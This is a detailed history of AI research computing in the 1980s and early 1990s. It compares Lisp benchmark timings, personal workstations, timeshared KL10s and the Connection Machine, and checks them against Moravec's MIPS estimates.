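Gabriel timed TAK(18, 12, 6), which gives 7 after 63,609 calls and 47,706 subtractions. These counts fit the definition, since 15,902 of the calls recurse, each making three subtractions and four further calls. When Stanford received its first Dolphins, McCarthy wanted to test one with a function by Ikuo Takeuchi but misremembered it. The result was TAK, and Gabriel had gathered many timings before anyone noticed the mistake.

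*Takeuchi function of various types* (1984), Gabriel's working file, contains all the results. These are for compiled programs.

| Machine | Lisp system | Seconds | Microseconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox Dorado | Interlisp, February 1983 | 0.526 | 8 |
| KL10 at Stanford | MacLisp | 0.564 | 9 |
| Symbolics 3600 | March 1983 | 0.590 | 9 |
| VAX-11/780 | Franz Lisp, fastest settings | 1.1 | 17 |
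| Apollo workstation (68000) | Portable Standard Lisp | 1.68 | 26 |
| CADR | ZetaLisp | 3.1 | 49 |
| Xerox Dolphin | Interlisp, May 1982, display on | 5.23 | 82 |

The 68000 was the Motorola microprocessor in most early workstations. A Cray-1 supercomputer took 0.048 seconds, which is relevant to the question of the largest machine accessible to the field. Of the personal machines, only the Dorado and the 3600 matched a KL10. The CADR was more than five times slower than the KL10, and the Dolphin was nine times slower.

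### How far TAK can mislead

The same VAX model could be among the slowest or the fastest machines in this table, depending on how its owner set up the compiler.

| Franz Lisp on a VAX-11/780 | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Any type of number, debugging calls | 27.6 |
| Small whole numbers only, debugging calls | 8.1 |
| Small whole numbers only, normal calls | 2.1 |
| Small whole numbers only, direct calls | 1.1 |

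In the slowest version, the program checks each number's type before every subtraction and comparison. Telling the compiler to expect only small whole numbers removes those checks and makes the program 3.4 times as fast. The debugging setting slows each function call so that the programmer can trace it, and switching to normal calls speeds up the program by another factor of almost four. Direct calls jump straight to the function's code and nearly double the speed again. Together, these changes make the program run 25 times as fast on the same hardware.

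The settings can also reverse a comparison between two machines. The CADR handled all types of number without special instructions to the compiler. For a researcher who wanted that flexibility, the fair comparison is with a VAX that checked every number but used normal calls. The VAX took 7.7 seconds with those settings, and the CADR was two and a half times as fast. But the CADR took almost three times as long as the VAX did with its fastest settings.

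Even with good settings, speed depended on the choice of Lisp. *Best times for each machine/dialect* (1982) lists the VAX's best time as 1.1 seconds with Franz Lisp, 2.7 with NIL and 4.24 with Interlisp. Software improvements also cut the Dolphin's time on TAK from 11.2 seconds in November 1981 to 5.7 seconds two months later, with no change in the processor.

*LISP Evaluation and Timing* (Masinter and Gabriel, 1982) explains why the Dolphin, whose software Larry Masinter worked on at Xerox, had been so slow. A MIPS rating for the processor would not have captured any of the causes. An average function call took about 100 microseconds, and calls used about a third of the machine's time. Creating one list cell took about 800 microseconds, against 10 on a DEC-2060, a version of the PDP-10 with a KL10 processor. Refreshing the display and checking the keyboard took up to 30 percent of the processor's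 cycles. Gabriel's later figures confirm that the display slowed the machine, since turning it off cut the time for TAK from 5.23 to 3.84 seconds.

TAK also overstates the speed of a machine with a cache, because the whole program fits in the cache. When Gabriel ran TAK on Stanford's KL10 with the cache switched off, the elapsed time rose from 0.75 to 6.95 seconds. Large Lisp programs use the cache less effectively, so the KL10 would have had less of an advantage when running them.

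Gabriel's book says that TAK, a small test, took 71 percent as long on a 68000 as on a VAX when written in C. His working file lists 1.9 seconds for the 68000 and 1.35 for the VAX, so the book seems to have the ratio backwards. The 68000 was poor at separating a value from the bits that record its type, and Gabriel estimated from a wider set of tests that it ran Lisp at about 40 percent of the VAX's speed, slower than either TAK figure would suggest.

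### BOYER, a larger test

Robert Boyer, who worked on programs that prove theorems, wrote a benchmark that resembles ordinary AI work much more closely. BOYER stores about a hundred rules, such as the rule that "x is greater than y" means the same as "y is less than x". It applies them repeatedly to a logical statement until the statement is in a standard form, and then checks that the result is always true. One run performs about 3.3 million of the operations that Gabriel counted and creates 226,464 list cells.

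At one word per cell, the last figure means that a single run uses 86 percent of the PDP-10's address space. The Lisp system needs room too, so a PDP-10 had to stop and reclaim memory during the run. On an LM-2, the same cells would take less than 3 percent of its address space.

| Machine | Lisp system | Proof, seconds | Memory work, seconds | Total, seconds | Total ÷ KL10 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
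| Symbolics 3600 | Common Lisp | 12.0 | 2.9 | 14.9 | 0.8 |
| KL10 at Stanford | MacLisp | 6.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 1.0 |
| DEC-2060 | Portable Standard Lisp | 12.0 | 11.6 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| Xerox Dorado | Interlisp | 17.1 | 13.2 | 30.3 | 1.7 |
| VAX-11/780 | Portable Standard Lisp | 21.3 | 20.0 | 41.3 | 2.3 |
| Symbolics LM-2 | ZetaLisp | 45.0 | – | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Sun-2/120 | Portable Standard Lisp | 31.3 | 15.0 | 46.3 | 2.6 |
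| DEC-2060 | Interlisp | 25.5 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 2.9 |
| VAX-11/780 | Common Lisp | 46.8 | 40.9 | 87.7 | 4.9 |
| PERQ | Spice Lisp | 125.4 | – | 125.4 | 6.9 |
| Xerox Dolphin | Interlisp | 101.1 | 31.3 | 132.4 | 7.3 |

Memory work is garbage collection on most machines. On the 3600 it is probably time spent moving pages to and from disk.

The KL10 finished the proof itself in about half the time the 3600 took, but it spent almost twice as long reclaiming memory as it had on the proof. The 3600 therefore gave its answer sooner, despite its slower processor. A larger address space could shorten a researcher's wait in a way that a comparison of processors would not predict.

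Portable Standard Lisp gives the cleanest comparison with the VAX because it ran on several machines. Under it, the DEC-2060 was 1.7 times as fast as the VAX on TAK and 1.8 times as fast on BOYER. Gabriel says the DEC-2060's KL10 processor was 20 percent faster than the earlier version, which would put the earlier version at about 1.5 VAX MIPS, the figure in the text of Moravec's 1998 paper. These results also support the MACSYMA user's complaint that the VAX did not deserve its rating, at least by comparison with a KL10.

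On the same scale, the Sun-2/120 ran at 0.6 to 0.9 VAX MIPS, so this 68000 workstation had almost reached Carnegie Mellon's target by 1984. The PERQ is best compared with the VAX running Common Lisp, because the two shared much of the same compiler. By that comparison, the PERQ ran at 0.4 VAX MIPS on TAK and 0.7 on BOYER.

The other personal machines ran different Lisps, so their ratings are rougher. Measured against the VAX's Portable Standard Lisp on BOYER, the Dolphin comes to 0.2 or 0.3 VAX MIPS, the LM-2 to between 0.5 and 0.9, and the Dorado to about 1.3. The 3600 reaches 1.8 on the proof alone and 2.8 on the total. Moravec's figure of about 1 MIPS is about right for what most AI groups could buy in the early 1980s, though it is too high for the Dolphin. It is too low for groups with 3600s, because those machines gave them two or three times as much from 1983.

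### What a Dolphin was worth to one person

Daniel Weinreb, one of the designers of MIT's Lisp machine, wrote to Gabriel on 14 November 1981 about a comparison by Masinter, who thought only clock times were worth measuring. Masinter had timed KLONE, a large knowledge-representation program, on a Dolphin and on a shared machine at various loads. The two took equally long when the shared machine had a load average of 1.5. Weinreb could not remember whether the shared machine was a DECsystem-20 or a KL10. This matters little if it was a 2060, the DECsystem-20 model with a KL10 processor, but the series also had smaller models. Weinreb thought the test much more informative than the TAK benchmark.

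If the load average includes the test program, each program on the shared machine got

s ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 s

where s is the speed of the whole machine. One Dolphin therefore gave its user as much as two-thirds of a DECsystem-20. At a load of 6, the shared machine gave each program only a sixth, so the Dolphin was four times as fast for the person waiting. The shared machine was faster only when its load fell below 1.5, which on many machines meant late at night.

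The comparison seems hard to reconcile with TAK, on which the Dolphin of that month was twenty times slower than a KL10. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of Lisp. The KL10's time is for MacLisp, a lean system with an excellent compiler, while the Dolphin ran Interlisp. On a 2060, Interlisp took from 2 to 13 seconds to run TAK, depending on how the programmer compiled TAK and how much space Interlisp had for swapping code in and out. The slowest kind of function call in Interlisp on the 2060 took about 100 microseconds, the same as an average call on the Dolphin. A program as large as KLONE may well have made many of these slow calls.

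Gabriel's own measurements support the use of load averages here. He timed a program on Stanford's KL10 at loads from 0.2 to 10 and found that, above a load of 1, the clock time rose in a straight line:

clock time = C × [1 + K × (L − 1)]

C is the time on an idle machine, L is the load average, and K is a constant for the machine. If K is 1, this is the same as the share s ÷ L.

The last column of the BOYER table can then be read as a break-even load, at which a KL10 running MacLisp would have been as slow as each of the other machines. For an LM-2 this is 2.5, so at a load of 5 an LM-2 user got answers twice as fast as someone on the shared KL10, although the LM-2's processor was much slower. A 3600 was faster than even an idle KL10, but a MacLisp user who moved to a Dolphin gained speed only if the KL10's load was above 7.

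The Dolphin compares much better for someone who already used Interlisp. BOYER took 132 seconds on it and 53 on a DEC-2060, so the break-even load was 2.5. Masinter's estimate of 1.5 is lower still, perhaps because large programs on a shared machine also competed for memory. His estimate is second-hand and rests on one program, so 2.5 is the safer number for Interlisp. At that number, a researcher who moved to a Dolphin from a DEC-2060 with a load of 5 still got twice the computing power.

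A shared KL10 ran at 1.5 VAX MIPS, so at a load of 5 each user had about 0.3. The LM-2, rated at 0.5 to 0.9, gave its user two or three times that, and the 3600 gave six to nine times. In these laboratories, the computing power available to each user rose severalfold in the early 1980s, while the speed of the machines fell or stayed the same.

Gabriel wrote that personal machines often gave a much better working environment, but that a timeshared machine was preferable for work that needed the highest possible speed. For example, a CADR user with one urgent computation would have done better to run it on a KL10 at 3 am.

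### EURISKO and the use of nights

A personal machine also stood idle when its owner went home. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, used Xerox Lisp machines overnight to run EURISKO, a program designed to discover useful rules of thumb and improve them. In the morning he looked through the results and discarded rules he thought worthless. In its best-known application, EURISKO helped him design a fleet of spaceships for the war game Traveller, and the fleet won a national tournament in 1981.

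EURISKO's total computing depends on how many machines Lenat used at once and for how many nights, but the value of one night is easy to estimate. By the BOYER times for Interlisp, a Dolphin did about two-fifths of the work of a DEC-2060. On the scale that rates a KL10 at 1 MIPS, a twelve-hour night on one Dolphin therefore comes to

12 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 million instructions per second = 17 billion instructions

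A night on the Dolphin provided less than half the computing of a night alone on a KL10. That was slightly more than the 14 billion instructions available between 2 and 6 am, the only quiet hours Moravec could count on for the Stanford Cart. Thirteen nights on the Dolphin would equal a weekend alone on the KL10.

A personal workstation let Lenat run his program for those thirteen nights in a row without negotiating with colleagues or coming in at 2 am, and the program would not slow down when other people arrived in the morning. In a building with many Dolphins, he could also borrow the machines of people who had gone home, provided the work split into parts that could run separately. Simulated fleet battles split up easily, but a single long proof would have been limited to the speed of one Dolphin.

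## Fast workstations and the end of the plateau, 1986 to 1994

The Sun-2 workstations of 1984 ran Lisp at 0.6 to 0.9 VAX MIPS, so Moravec's figure of about 1 MIPS would fit them well, but he gives it to their successor, the Sun-3, which was clearly faster. Workstations with ten times the speed went on sale in 1987 and cost less than $10,000 by early 1989. When the plateau ended therefore depends mostly on how soon laboratories bought them.

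### How fast a Sun-3 was

Sun Microsystems (1985) announced the Sun-3 on 10 September 1985. The Sun-3 used Motorola's 68020 processor, and the company promised two to six times the speed of most existing systems. More models followed over the next two years. In its December 1988 price list, Sun Microsystems (1988) rated the slowest model, the 3/50, at 1.5 MIPS, the 3/100 series at 2, the 3/60 at 3 and the 3/200 series at 4.

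*desktop super computers*, an online discussion from 1986, reports that the Sun-3/160, one of the 2-MIPS models, ran the Dhrystone benchmark about 2.2 times as fast as a VAX-11/780. Scaling that result by clock rate gives 3.3 MIPS for the 3/260, so one contributor doubted Sun's figure of 4. Another replied that the 3/260 also had a cache, which the 3/160 lacked.

The University of York's *sun 360* (2022), a page about a workstation from its computer science department, rates the 3/60 at 1.5 MIPS, half of Sun's figure. This looks too low, because the 3/60 had the same processor as the 3/160 with a 20 percent faster clock, which suggests about 2.6 MIPS.

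Moravec's price for a Sun-3, about $10,000, is more accurate. Weiser (1986), in *(relatively) cheap Unix boxes summary*, priced a 3/50 with a disk and tape drive at $13,900, or about $11,100 after the 20 percent university discount. For roughly $10,000, a researcher got 1.5 MIPS in 1986 and 2.5 to 3 MIPS from a 3/60 a year or two later.

### Ten MIPS for $40,000, then for $9,000

The first Sun-4 appeared on 8 July 1987. It used SPARC, Sun's own RISC processor, and Sun rated it at 10 MIPS. Dow Jones News Service's *Sun Microsystems Introduces Sun-4 Series Of Workstations* (1987) lists the Sun-4/260 at $39,900 and an upgrade to the same speed for Sun-3/260 owners at $13,900. Sun named AI development as one of its main markets and announced a set of AI programming tools priced at $3,500.

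Less than two years later, two companies were selling workstations that fast for about a quarter of the price. Digital's DECstation 3100 had a RISC processor from a company called MIPS. Sun responded with the SPARCstation 1, announced on 12 April 1989.

| Machine | On sale | Price | Maker's rating, MIPS | Benchmark rating, VAX MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-3/160 | September 1985 | $25,400 in 1988 | 2 | 2.2 |
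| Sun-3/50 | early 1986 | $5,495 in 1988 | 1.5 | – |
| Sun-3/60 | 1987 | $9,450 in 1988 | 3 | – |
| Sun-4/260 | July 1987 | $39,900 | 10 | – |
| NeXT Computer | October 1988 | $6,500 to universities | – | – |
| DECstation 3100 | January 1989 | about $9,000 | 14 | 10.1 |
| SPARCstation 1 | April 1989 | $8,995 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| SPARCstation 2 | late 1990 | – | – | 22–25 |
| SPARCstation 10/30 | 1992 | $18,495 | – | 45 |

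The Sun-3 and SPARCstation 1 prices do not include a disk. Most of the later benchmark ratings are SPEC scores from McCallum's table. That table gives the SPARCstation 2 a score of 25 on SPEC's 1989 suite. DiMarco (1995), a list of SPEC results by a systems manager at the University of Toronto, gives it 21.8 for integer work on the 1992 suite. DiMarco is also the source for the SPARCstation 10.

The NeXT Computer was the first product of the company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple. A reasonable estimate of its speed is 4 or 5 MIPS, because its 68030 processor was a slightly improved version of the 68020 in the 4-MIPS Sun-3/260 and ran at the same clock rate.

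Sun and Digital both rated their 1989 machines too high. *San Francisco Product Introduction*, a summary of the SPARCstation launch, says that Digital's 14 MIPS came from Dhrystone, but that both machines ran at about 10 on SPEC's application programs. If Sun overstated the Sun-4/260's speed by the same proportion as the SPARCstation 1's, the Sun-4/260 ran at about 8 VAX MIPS. The DECstation would then be the first personal workstation to reach ten times the speed of a VAX-11/780.

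Cyrus (1989), whose research group used only Suns, noted that about $9,000 would buy a 10-MIPS machine from Digital. Cyrus calls it a "Vaxstation 3100", but that model was much slower, so the machine was probably the DECstation. Miller (1989), in *New Sun announcements and pricing*, adds that some universities could get a DECstation for the price of a SPARCstation 1 or less. Cyrus was commenting in a discussion of Sun's February 1989 offer to turn a 3/50 into a 3/60 with 8 megabytes of memory for $6,650. In the same discussion Jay (1989), in *3/50 upgrade product announcement from Sun*, objected that Sun's new operating system needed that much memory to run reasonably, which more than doubled the price of the cheapest useful machine.

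Similarly priced and equipped workstations got much faster between 1986 and 1989. In May 1986, Weiser's $13,900 bought 1.5 MIPS, 4 megabytes of memory, a disk and a tape drive. In April 1989, a SPARCstation 1 with 8 megabytes, two disks and a tape drive cost $13,595 and ran at 10 VAX MIPS. Speed had risen by a factor of 6.7 in 35 months, doubling about every 13 months. A group that kept spending the same amount on each workstation could therefore have had nearly yearly doubling from 1986, though Moravec dates yearly doubling from 1990.

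### How much of the gain reached Lisp programs

Richard Acuff of Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL) tested 22 combinations of machine and Lisp system between October 1987 and January 1989, using two programs that the laboratory ran every day. He ran SOAR, a general problem-solving program, on a sliding-tile puzzle. BB1 organises problem-solving around a shared store of data, and its test added, looked up and deleted items in that store. Each program had about 10,000 lines of code, so these tests were much larger than TAK. Acuff measured elapsed time under normal working conditions, with windows open and networking on.

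| Machine | BB1, seconds | SOAR, seconds | Speed on BB1 (Sun-3/75 = 1) | Speed on SOAR (Sun-3/75 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI Explorer II Plus | 17 | 62 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| TI Explorer II | about 26 | 94 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Sun-4/280 | 34 | 82 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Compaq 386 | 47 | 126 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Sun-4/260 | 56 | 58 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Sun-3/260 | 62 | 154 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| TI Explorer I | 87 | 369 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
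| Sun-3/75 | 90 | 278 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Symbolics 3645 | 111 | 193 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| DEC MicroVAX II | 207 | 1,851 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The Explorers were Texas Instruments' Lisp machines, and the Symbolics 3645 belonged to the 3600 series. The Suns and the Compaq, a personal computer, all ran a Lisp from one company.

The Sun-3/75 had the same processor as the 2-MIPS Sun-3/160. By Sun's ratings, a Sun-4 should have been five times as fast as the Sun-3/75, but it ran Lisp 1.6 to 4.8 times as fast. The two Sun-4 models had the same processor, and Acuff could not explain why their results differed so much. If the Sun-3/75 is counted as 2 MIPS, the Sun-4s ran Lisp at roughly 3 to 10 MIPS, the Explorer II at 6 or 7, and the Explorer I at 1.5 to 2.

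These tests do not support rating a Sun-3 at 1 MIPS. The Sun-3/75 was 2.3 and 6.7 times as fast as the MicroVAX II, a small VAX about as fast as the 11/780. The larger factor is partly due to a poor Lisp system on the MicroVAX.

A slow display could also cancel much of the benefit of a faster processor. When SOAR printed a running account of its work, the Sun-4/280 solved the puzzle in 35 seconds and the Sun-3/75 in 82, a 2.3-fold difference. Turning most of that output off cut the times to 15 and 67 seconds, which made the Sun-4/280 4.5 times as fast.

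### What KSL owned in 1989

A brochure from about 1989 lists KSL's equipment. For Lisp work, KSL had 34 Explorers, 2 Symbolics machines, 3 Sun-3/75s and 4 NeXTs. Staff did much of their routine computing on 80 Macintosh IIs, 15 of which had a microExplorer, a Lisp processor on a plug-in board. KSL was well funded, with grants from the Defense Department's research agency and the National Institutes of Health, and gifts from computer makers.

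The brochure does not separate the first Explorer from the Explorer II. Depending on the mix of the two, the typical Lisp workstation at KSL ran at between 1.5 and 7 MIPS, which was above the plateau but less than a tenfold rise.

KSL's fastest computer, a Sun-4/280 rated at 10 MIPS, did little of the lab's AI research. It had become the core of SUMEX-AIM, the national service that in 1980 ran on two KI10s of about 0.6 MIPS each. KSL used the machine mainly for email, file storage, printing and remote access, and was moving even email to people's own workstations.

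The laboratory also had a good reason to keep its Lisp machines when faster processors became available. An Explorer I took 327 seconds to compile BB1 and 87 to run it, about 7 minutes in all. The Sun-4/280 ran the program in less than half the time but took 482 seconds to compile it, for a total of about 8.5 minutes. An Explorer II did both in about 2 minutes. Programmers rarely recompiled a whole system, so the difference in daily work was smaller, but a researcher who changed programs all day could well prefer the machine with the lower MIPS rating. Acuff advised giving the software environment at least as much weight as speed when choosing a machine. He thought that once a machine was "fast enough", factors such as software and cost would nearly always decide the choice.

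This gives some support to Moravec's remark that researchers kept slow machines partly from habit, although the habit had practical advantages.

### Moravec's dates for the end

Moravec's own statements about these years give very different speeds.

| Machines he describes | Date | MIPS | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| "widely available computers" | end of the 1980s | 10 | 1998 paper |
| low-end personal computer | 1990 | 1 | 1998 paper |
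| workstation for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon | 1992 | 15 | 1998 paper |
| SPARCstation 2 on his own desk | 1992 | 20 | 1998 discussion |
| personal computers | 1993 | 10 | *Power and Presence* |
| machines running AI and robotics programs | 1994 | 30 | 1998 paper |
| personal computers | 1995 | 30 | *Power and Presence* |

Most of these differences arise because the figures describe different kinds of machine. The 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s fits a $9,000 workstation, while the 1 MIPS of 1990 belongs to a personal computer that cost $1,000, so they can both be true. The 20 MIPS Moravec recalls in the discussion with Hanson agrees well with DiMarco's 21.8 for the SPARCstation 2. Moravec was then on sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, so the desk may not have been at a university.

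Moravec's *Power and Presence* gives dates for personal computer speeds that seem late compared with the machines on sale. McCallum lists a Dell at 8.7 MIPS for $7,899 in 1990 and another at 11.1 MIPS for $2,999 in 1991, two years before Moravec's date for 10 MIPS. By 1993 the same $2,999 bought 62 MIPS, and by 1995 a slightly cheaper Dell reached 140 MIPS, while Moravec gives 30 for that year. His figures are consistently two or three years behind new machines, which is roughly what one would expect if he meant the computers people already had.

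They also fit a simple curve that starts at 1 MIPS in 1990 and doubles every year. It gives 8 MIPS in 1993, 32 in 1995 and 128 in 1997, close to his 10, 30 and "over 100". But the curve gives a researcher in 1992 only 4 MIPS, a fifth of the speed of the machine on Moravec's desk.

One inconsistency remains in Moravec's 1998 paper. Its history follows the machines that AI groups bought in the 1980s, ending with the $10,000 Sun-3, but for 1990 it gives the speed of a $1,000 personal computer. KSL did its Lisp work on far more expensive machines, and Moravec and the Carnegie Mellon speech group were both using workstations in 1992. With a $10,000 workstation, the 1990 figure would have been 10 MIPS or more. The last few years of the plateau therefore come largely from switching to a cheaper class of machine.

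### When laboratories passed 10 MIPS

A laboratory did not get faster on the day a new workstation went on sale, because it replaced its old ones gradually. If it replaces a fraction r of its machines each year, and every new one runs at 10 MIPS or more, half its machines will have reached that speed after

1 ÷ (2 × r) years

A well-funded laboratory might replace a third of its machines each year. If it began buying SPARCstations or DECstations in mid-1989, half of its researchers would have had 10 MIPS by the end of 1990. A typical laboratory that replaced a fifth each year would have reached that point at the end of 1991, or at the end of 1992 if it kept buying cheaper, slower machines until mid-1990. By then even Sun's low-end models were fast enough. DiMarco gives 13.8 for the SPARCstation IPC of 1990 and 18.2 for the ELC of 1991. The replacement rates are guesses, but they would have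 to be very wrong to move these dates by more than a year or two.

A few sources suggest how early individual groups moved to fast workstations. Moran (1989) wrote *Notes on Sun Product Announcements* from SRI's AI group two weeks after the SPARCstation launch, which shows interest but not a purchase. In March 1990 Roberts (1990), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *upgrade a 3/260* buying a 22-MIPS Sun-compatible machine for $18,500 and keeping an older Sun-3/260, but Los Alamos was much richer than most AI laboratories. In Britain, Tech Monitor gave the price of a SPARCstation 1 as £7,500, slightly below the £8,000 to £16,000 that the University of York says a Sun typically cost. A department that could afford the older Suns could therefore afford the new one when it next had money to spend.

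A well-funded AI laboratory probably reached 10 MIPS on its researchers' ordinary machines between 1989 and 1991, closer to 1989 if it bought RISC workstations as soon as they became cheap and closer to 1991 if it had many Lisp machines, as KSL did. A typical laboratory probably reached that speed between 1991 and 1993. Moravec's date of 1990 for the tenfold rise is reasonable for well-funded laboratories, but machine speeds had begun to climb above 1 MIPS about four years earlier, with the first Sun-3s.

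## The Connection Machine, supercomputers and chess machines

Before 1990, a few AI groups could use machines much larger than a workstation. Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or the best one, and saw a problem with either answer. If it depended on the median computer, he wrote, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the most powerful one, Moravec needed evidence of how powerful that was from 1960 to 1990. Hanson thought AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

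Moravec replied the same day with two reasons why AI had lacked faster computers. The minor one was that McCarthy and others thought more power unnecessary and taught generations of students to think so too, especially in abstract reasoning. The major one was that AI had too little money. He wrote that even the pooled "few millions" spent on AI over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. Supercomputers were also scarce. Most went to the nuclear weapons laboratories or the National Security Agency's codebreakers, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines.

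This was true in the 1960s, when all the PDP-6s in AI groups together cost less than one CDC 6600, but not in the 1980s. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, planned to spend $600 million on its Strategic Computing Program in its first five years, according to *Final Report*, an MIT course paper on the company that made the Connection Machine. The program paid for more than AI, but a small part of that sum would have bought several supercomputers. Individual groups were still short of money for equipment. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes the lack of cheap computing power as one of the main concerns of DARPA's researchers in the early 1980s.

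### Would pooling have helped?

Moravec estimated that taking the equipment from 99 percent of AI sites and giving it to the other 1 percent would have raised each remaining researcher's computer power a hundredfold, "about a seven year advantage". The seven-year figure is based on power doubling every year, as it did in 1998. At the two-year doubling he gives for 1960 to 1980, a hundredfold gain would have been worth about thirteen years. But he thought the political fallout would have cut AI's funding by 90 percent. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's own logic, concentrating the equipment would still have sped up progress. The remaining researchers would have had ten times their former power.

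Moravec then described a simple model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that costs $100,000 a year and runs at 100 MIPS in the first year. The cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If ten researchers share the whole budget instead, each has a machine costing $10 million a year, and AI could arrive in year 14.

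He did not believe ten people could do it. Research needs a lot of trial and error, he wrote, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines.

Moravec's answer weakens the case for judging the field by the speed of a single machine. If the number of people making trials matters, giving a thousand researchers a 1-MIPS computer each was progress, although it did not raise the line on his chart.

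### How the Connection Machine worked

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine as a graduate student at MIT's AI Laboratory. A university laboratory could not afford to build it, so in May 1983 he and Minsky helped found the company Thinking Machines. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, reports that private investors put in $16 million and that DARPA added a $4.5 million contract.

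A full machine had 65,536 processors, each with its own small memory. An ordinary computer, called the front end, ran the main program and broadcast one instruction at a time to all of them. Each processor either carried out the instruction on the data in its own memory or ignored it, depending on its internal state. For example, to double the negative numbers in a set of a million, the front end would first instruct every processor to check its numbers and then instruct those with a negative number to double it.

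Processors exchanged data through a communication network. They formed a hypercube, in which any two of N processors are at most log₂ N steps apart, or 16 steps for 65,536 processors. A router directed the messages, so a program could connect any processor to any other. Hillis wanted this flexibility for semantic networks, which represent knowledge as concepts joined by links. Each processor could hold one concept, and connections between processors could represent the links.

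Each processor handled one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps. At a peak of 1,000 MIPS for the whole machine, one processor ran at

1,000 million ÷ 65,536 = about 15,000 instructions per second

which is slower than an IBM 704. The machine was fast only when nearly all its processors had something to do.

The image filter from Moravec's 1976 essay, which took a PDP-10 ten seconds, suits this design well. The image has 65,536 points, one for each processor. The first Connection Machine could in principle apply the filter in a hundredth of a second, because each processor needs data only from its neighbours.

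A small amount of work that cannot be done in parallel can remove most of this advantage. Suppose a program has a billion instructions, and 1 percent of them must run on a 1-MIPS front end. That 1 percent takes 10 seconds, while the other 99 percent takes about 1 second at 1,000 MIPS. The program finishes in about 11 seconds, an effective speed of about 91 MIPS.

| | CM-1 | CM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 1985 | April 1987 |
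| Processors in a full machine | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Memory per processor | 4K bits | 64K bits |
| Total memory | 32 MB | 512 MB |
| Peak speed, MIPS | 1,000–2,000 | 2,500 |
| Floating-point chips | none | 2,048 |
| Price | about $5 million | – |

The first CM-1 reached a customer in 1986, according to *Connection Machine*, a chronology of parallel computing. Taubes dates the CM-2 to April 1986, but that chronology and *Final Report* give 1987.

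At its lower rating, the CM-1 cost $5,000 per MIPS, about a third less than a Sun-3/50 with a disk, which cost about $7,400 per MIPS in 1986. The CM-1's main attraction was that a single program could use all of its computing power.

### What AI groups did with it

MIT's AI Laboratory bought a CM-1 at a large discount. Lewis Tucker, who had moved from the laboratory to Thinking Machines, used it to recognise flat objects and for stereo vision, which works out distances by comparing two images. VisionBib's bibliography *Multi-Processor Algorithms, Connection Machine, Hypercube* lists a November 1986 MIT memo by Little, Blelloch and Cass on vision algorithms for the machine, followed by conference and journal versions in 1987 and 1989. It also lists papers on object recognition and vision by Tucker and colleagues from 1988 and 1990. So vision researchers used the machine for several years,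 but the list doesn't show how fast their programs ran.

At Thinking Machines, David Waltz and Craig Stanfill worked on memory-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding the most similar cases it has stored. This also fits the design, because each processor can hold one case and calculate how closely it matches the new problem at the same time as all the others. But Stanfill found that the comparisons worked better with floating-point numbers, which represent fractions and very large values, and the CM-1 had no hardware for them.

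Memory was a more general problem. Each CM-1 processor had only 4K bits, or 512 characters of text. *Final Report* says that Gerard Salton of Cornell University got "horrible" results when he tried to search documents on it, because whole documents had to fit into these small memories. Semantic networks had the same problem when a concept needed more than 4K bits. Data also had to enter through the front end, which was slow. For the image filter, loading the picture could easily take longer than processing it.

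People at Thinking Machines agreed with many of these complaints. Waltz called the CM-1's design "half-baked", and Stanfill considered it "a toy" for many of its intended uses. The CM-2 had sixteen times the memory and added floating-point chips, but by then the company was looking for customers outside AI. Hillis said that the CM-1 was aimed at AI researchers, while the CM-2 went mainly to scientists and oil companies.

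Few AI groups ever had a Connection Machine. Thinking Machines sold seven CM-1s, most of them with DARPA subsidies, and Taubes writes that few AI laboratories could afford one. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counts 24 Thinking Machines systems that DARPA had helped research sites to buy, but many of these did scientific rather than AI work. The subsidies came to $55 million, an average of $2.3 million per machine.

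Hanson also objected that many AI researchers had deliberately avoided problems that needed fast computers, such as vision and speech, and worked on problems they thought needed more knowledge. Moravec called this approach "a giant mistake", because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power. Hillis had hoped that the Connection Machine would help with common-sense reasoning, and later admitted that he had been "personally naive" about how hard it was. His experience gives Hanson some support, since a thousandfold increase in peak speed did not produce the expected progress. The support is limited, because the CM-1's small memories made it poor at storing the knowledge that such programs needed.

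### Moravec's 40 MIPS

During his 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, Moravec adapted a robot mapping program to a CM-2 with 4,096 processors, a sixteenth of the full number. He tried half a dozen versions and never got more than about 40 MIPS. That was twice the speed of his 20-MIPS SPARCstation 2, and he told Hanson that using two SPARCstations would have been "far better, cheaper and more convenient".

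The program mapped a robot's surroundings as a grid of cells. Each sensor reading gave evidence about which cells along a ray were empty and which held an object, and the program added this evidence to the map. The evidence was on a separate grid, which the program had to align with the map differently for each reading. A cell of evidence could therefore be on one processor and the matching map cell on a distant one, and the program spent most of its time moving data between them.

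*An Assessment of the Connection Machine* (Schreiber, 1990) supports this explanation. Schreiber worked at a research institute at NASA's Ames Research Center, where scientists had used a CM-2 extensively. He found that the router ran at roughly 1 percent of the speed of floating-point arithmetic, which made programs that relied on it unattractive. He lists AI among the fields where such programs are important. The machine also did not do particularly well on grid problems, because its built-in instructions moved many values unnecessarily.

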